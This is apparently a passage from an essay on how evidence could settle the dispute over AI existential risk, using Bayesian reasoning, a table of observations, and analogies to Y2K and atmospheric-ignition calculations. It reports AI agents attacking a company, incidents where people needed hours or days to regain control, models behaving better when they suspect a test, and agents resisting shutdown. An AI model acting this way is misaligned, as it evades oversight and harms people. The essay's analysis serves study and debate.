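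A claim that is hard to test may still be true, but great confidence in a claim that nobody has been able to check deserves suspicion. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that some endpoints are easier to predict than the paths to them. You can't predict where each molecule of an ice cube will go in hot water, but you can be sure that the cube will melt. However, that certainty comes from having seen ice melt many times, and nobody has yet observed a superintelligence.

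Whether their theory is testable also depends on which view you compare it with. It makes different predictions from the view that AI will remain a passive tool, and agents that organize themselves to attack a company fit their theory much better. It is harder to distinguish from the view that AI will become powerful and independent but turn out well, because both predict growing ability and occasional trouble, and their predictions differ only near the end. If that makes the pessimist's prediction untestable for now, the same applies to the optimist's.

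Working out what a hypothesis predicts takes some care. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* discusses the claim that recent developments should move any good Bayesian, including Yudkowsky himself, away from Yudkowsky's view. Chatbots that discuss ethics fluently, for example, are strong evidence against the view that AI wouldn't understand human values. But Russell worries that AI will understand those values without caring about them, and fluent discussion is about as likely if he's right as if he's wrong.

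One commenter on a repost of Barnett and colleagues' essay objected to its demand for specifically empirical evidence. An argument can also count as evidence if its premises are well supported. But in this case, the premises about what training produces have the least support, so experiments would help most there.

### Waiting for a fire alarm

Yudkowsky has long argued that people shouldn't wait for an unmistakable sign. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he described a 1960s psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a room while students filled in a questionnaire. Three-quarters of those sitting alone reported the smoke, but only a tenth did when two actors in the room ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave, and that no event before AGI will make it acceptable in the same way to act on AI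 risk. He also pointed out that inventors can misjudge their own progress. Wilbur Wright said he told his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew in 1903.

Katja Grace replied in 2021 that a fire alarm is the wrong model, because people respond to many large dangers without one. The adversarial collaboration gives her some support. Several concerned participants became less worried because the reaction to GPT-4 in 2023 was stronger than they had expected. The company pauses of 2026 also show that an alarming event can make people act, though so far only for a few weeks.

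If Yudkowsky is right, the evidence will come in small pieces. Eight independent pieces, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, have a combined ratio of 256, enough to raise someone's probability from 0.12% to more than 20%. But a person who waits for a decisive event may dismiss each piece separately and never multiply the ratios.

### The same test for the phantom claim

Sceptics should also say in advance what would prove them wrong. LeCun calls the Hugging Face attack totally preventable, but people could say this of almost any accident they survive and can investigate. If sceptics blame every incident on a badly built enclosure, nothing short of a catastrophe can count against their view that people can control AI, and by then it would be too late for the evidence to be useful.

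Some sceptics do hold views specific enough to be shown to be wrong. The participants in the 2023 study named events that would make them ten times as worried and estimated how likely those events were. Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded that they were partly wrong because they trusted companies too much. A sceptic could go further by naming a threshold, such as agents staying active for a month after their developer tried to shut them down, and saying how much reaching it would raise their estimate of the risk.

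### Where two rival camps agree

In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and two of his colleagues from *AI 2027* joined Narayanan and Kapoor to write down what the two sides agreed on. The magazine *Asterisk* published their statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

The two sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it were developed and deployed soon. This gives them a fairly clear test, because Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be wrong if strong AGI were built and widely used in the next few years.

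Both camps also agreed that AI would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks but might keep failing at everyday tasks. So neither GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect scores nor its weakness on some short office jobs is good evidence for one camp over the other.

On policy, they agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that governments need to be able to track what the companies are doing. Both thought a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and wanted governments to watch for one, but they disagreed about how likely it was.

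### What to watch for

Each observation below should be more likely under one view than the other. Some test whether AGI is coming, and others test whether it would be dangerous.

| Observation | If the danger is real | If it is a phantom | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stops improving for years despite heavy investment | Unlikely, if AGI is near | Likely, if AGI is remote or impossible | Not seen |
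| Misbehaviour changes as AI becomes more capable | It persists or becomes harder to detect | It falls as engineering improves | Mixed |
| Misbehaviour appears outside contrived tests | Increasingly, even in ordinary work | Rarely, with an obvious human mistake behind it | Real victims, but mostly during tests |
| AI research speeds up and sustains itself | Gains continue with little human help | Bottlenecks soon limit the gains | Faster, but still dependent on people |
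| Incidents grow or stay small | They become larger and harder to stop | People contain each one and learn from it | Larger, and contained so far |
| Countries agree to lasting restraint | Rivalry breaks the agreement, if AGI is inevitable | Possible, though unnecessary | Only short pauses and voluntary promises |

A plateau in AI progress would be the clearest test of whether AGI is near, but it would be little evidence about what happens if AGI arrives later. Lasting restraint would refute the strongest form of the inevitability claim, that nobody can stop developing AGI. It wouldn't show that the danger was imaginary, because the restraint itself could have prevented the harm.

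Models sometimes recognize tests and behave better in them, so a falling rate of misbehaviour isn't enough to show that they are safe. Good behaviour is more convincing when a model has a real opportunity to cheat and no reason to think anyone is watching. Researchers could compare how often models misbehave in these two situations as the models improve. A fall in both rates would support the sceptics, while a fall only when models suspect a test would support the pessimists.

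A single doubling in the speed of AI research is compatible with either view. If the speed-up were self-sustaining, progress would keep accelerating even when a company stopped adding staff and computing power. Outsiders can look for this only if companies publish their staffing and computing figures, which Anthropic has largely declined to do.

A single incident can be informative without being decisive. Suppose you think something like the Hugging Face attack was twice as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't. Your estimate of the probability that AI is dangerous should then rise from 20% to 33%, or from 0.12% to 0.24%. The trend in such incidents over the next few years would be stronger evidence than any one of them. An important measure is how long people take to regain control. It took days at Hugging Face and under an hour at AISI, not counting the time before anyone noticed that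 something was wrong.

### Evidence that fits both views

The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is weak evidence against the risk, because most pessimists didn't expect one by now. If someone thought there was a 20% chance that the danger was real, and a real danger had only a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2026, the absence of one should lower their estimate to about 19.8%. Predictions with short deadlines are easier to test. Marcus Williams, for example, reportedly gave a 70% chance of catastrophe within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. If three years pass under those conditions and everyone is still alive, that outcome will be 3.3 times as probable on a rival forecast of 1% as on his.

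The absence of a disaster is even harder to interpret when people have prepared for one. One of the sceptics in the 2023 study cited Y2K as an example of a frightening theory that had little to do with reality. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers feared that these programs would treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. The repairs may have worked, or most of them may have been unnecessary.

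Italy and South Korea spent far less than the United States on fixing the Y2K bug and also had few problems, which suggests that some of the spending was wasteful. But they benefited from software that suppliers had already repaired for everyone, and the bug was real. In Sheffield, it caused a hospital computer to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women and give more than 150 of them wrong results in screening for Down's syndrome.

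Engineers could also test for the Y2K bug in advance by setting a computer's clock forward to 2000 and seeing what broke. AI safety researchers have no equivalent test for superintelligence. If people spend heavily on AI safety and nothing terrible happens, they could therefore argue indefinitely about whether the spending was necessary. Forecasts written down beforehand would help, as would comparisons between developers that took different precautions.

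### A fear that theory could settle

Physicists once had to consider a danger they couldn't test by trial and error. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen, starting a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a report in August 1946, a year after the first bomb test.

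They compared the rate at which fusion would add energy to the hot gas with the rate at which radiation would carry it away. Even with assumptions that favoured the disaster, they found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, so the reaction would die out. They still wrote that the complexity of the argument and its thin experimental basis made further work "highly desirable".

Nobody can do a similar calculation for AI. The physicists knew which reactions mattered and had well-tested laws to describe them. AI researchers have no law for predicting a system's goals from its training, and no quantity that has to stay below a known limit for people to remain in control. Finding either might do more to settle the dispute than decades of incidents.

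An estimate of risk has to include the chance that the reasoning behind it is mistaken, because even good theory can leave something out. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. One participant in the 2023 study put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1% chance that the argument for that figure is wrong, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is about one in 10,000, which is 100,000 times higher than the participant's estimate. The same applies to MIRI's estimate of more than 90% if governments don't intervene, which leaves less than 10% for all the ways its argument could fail.
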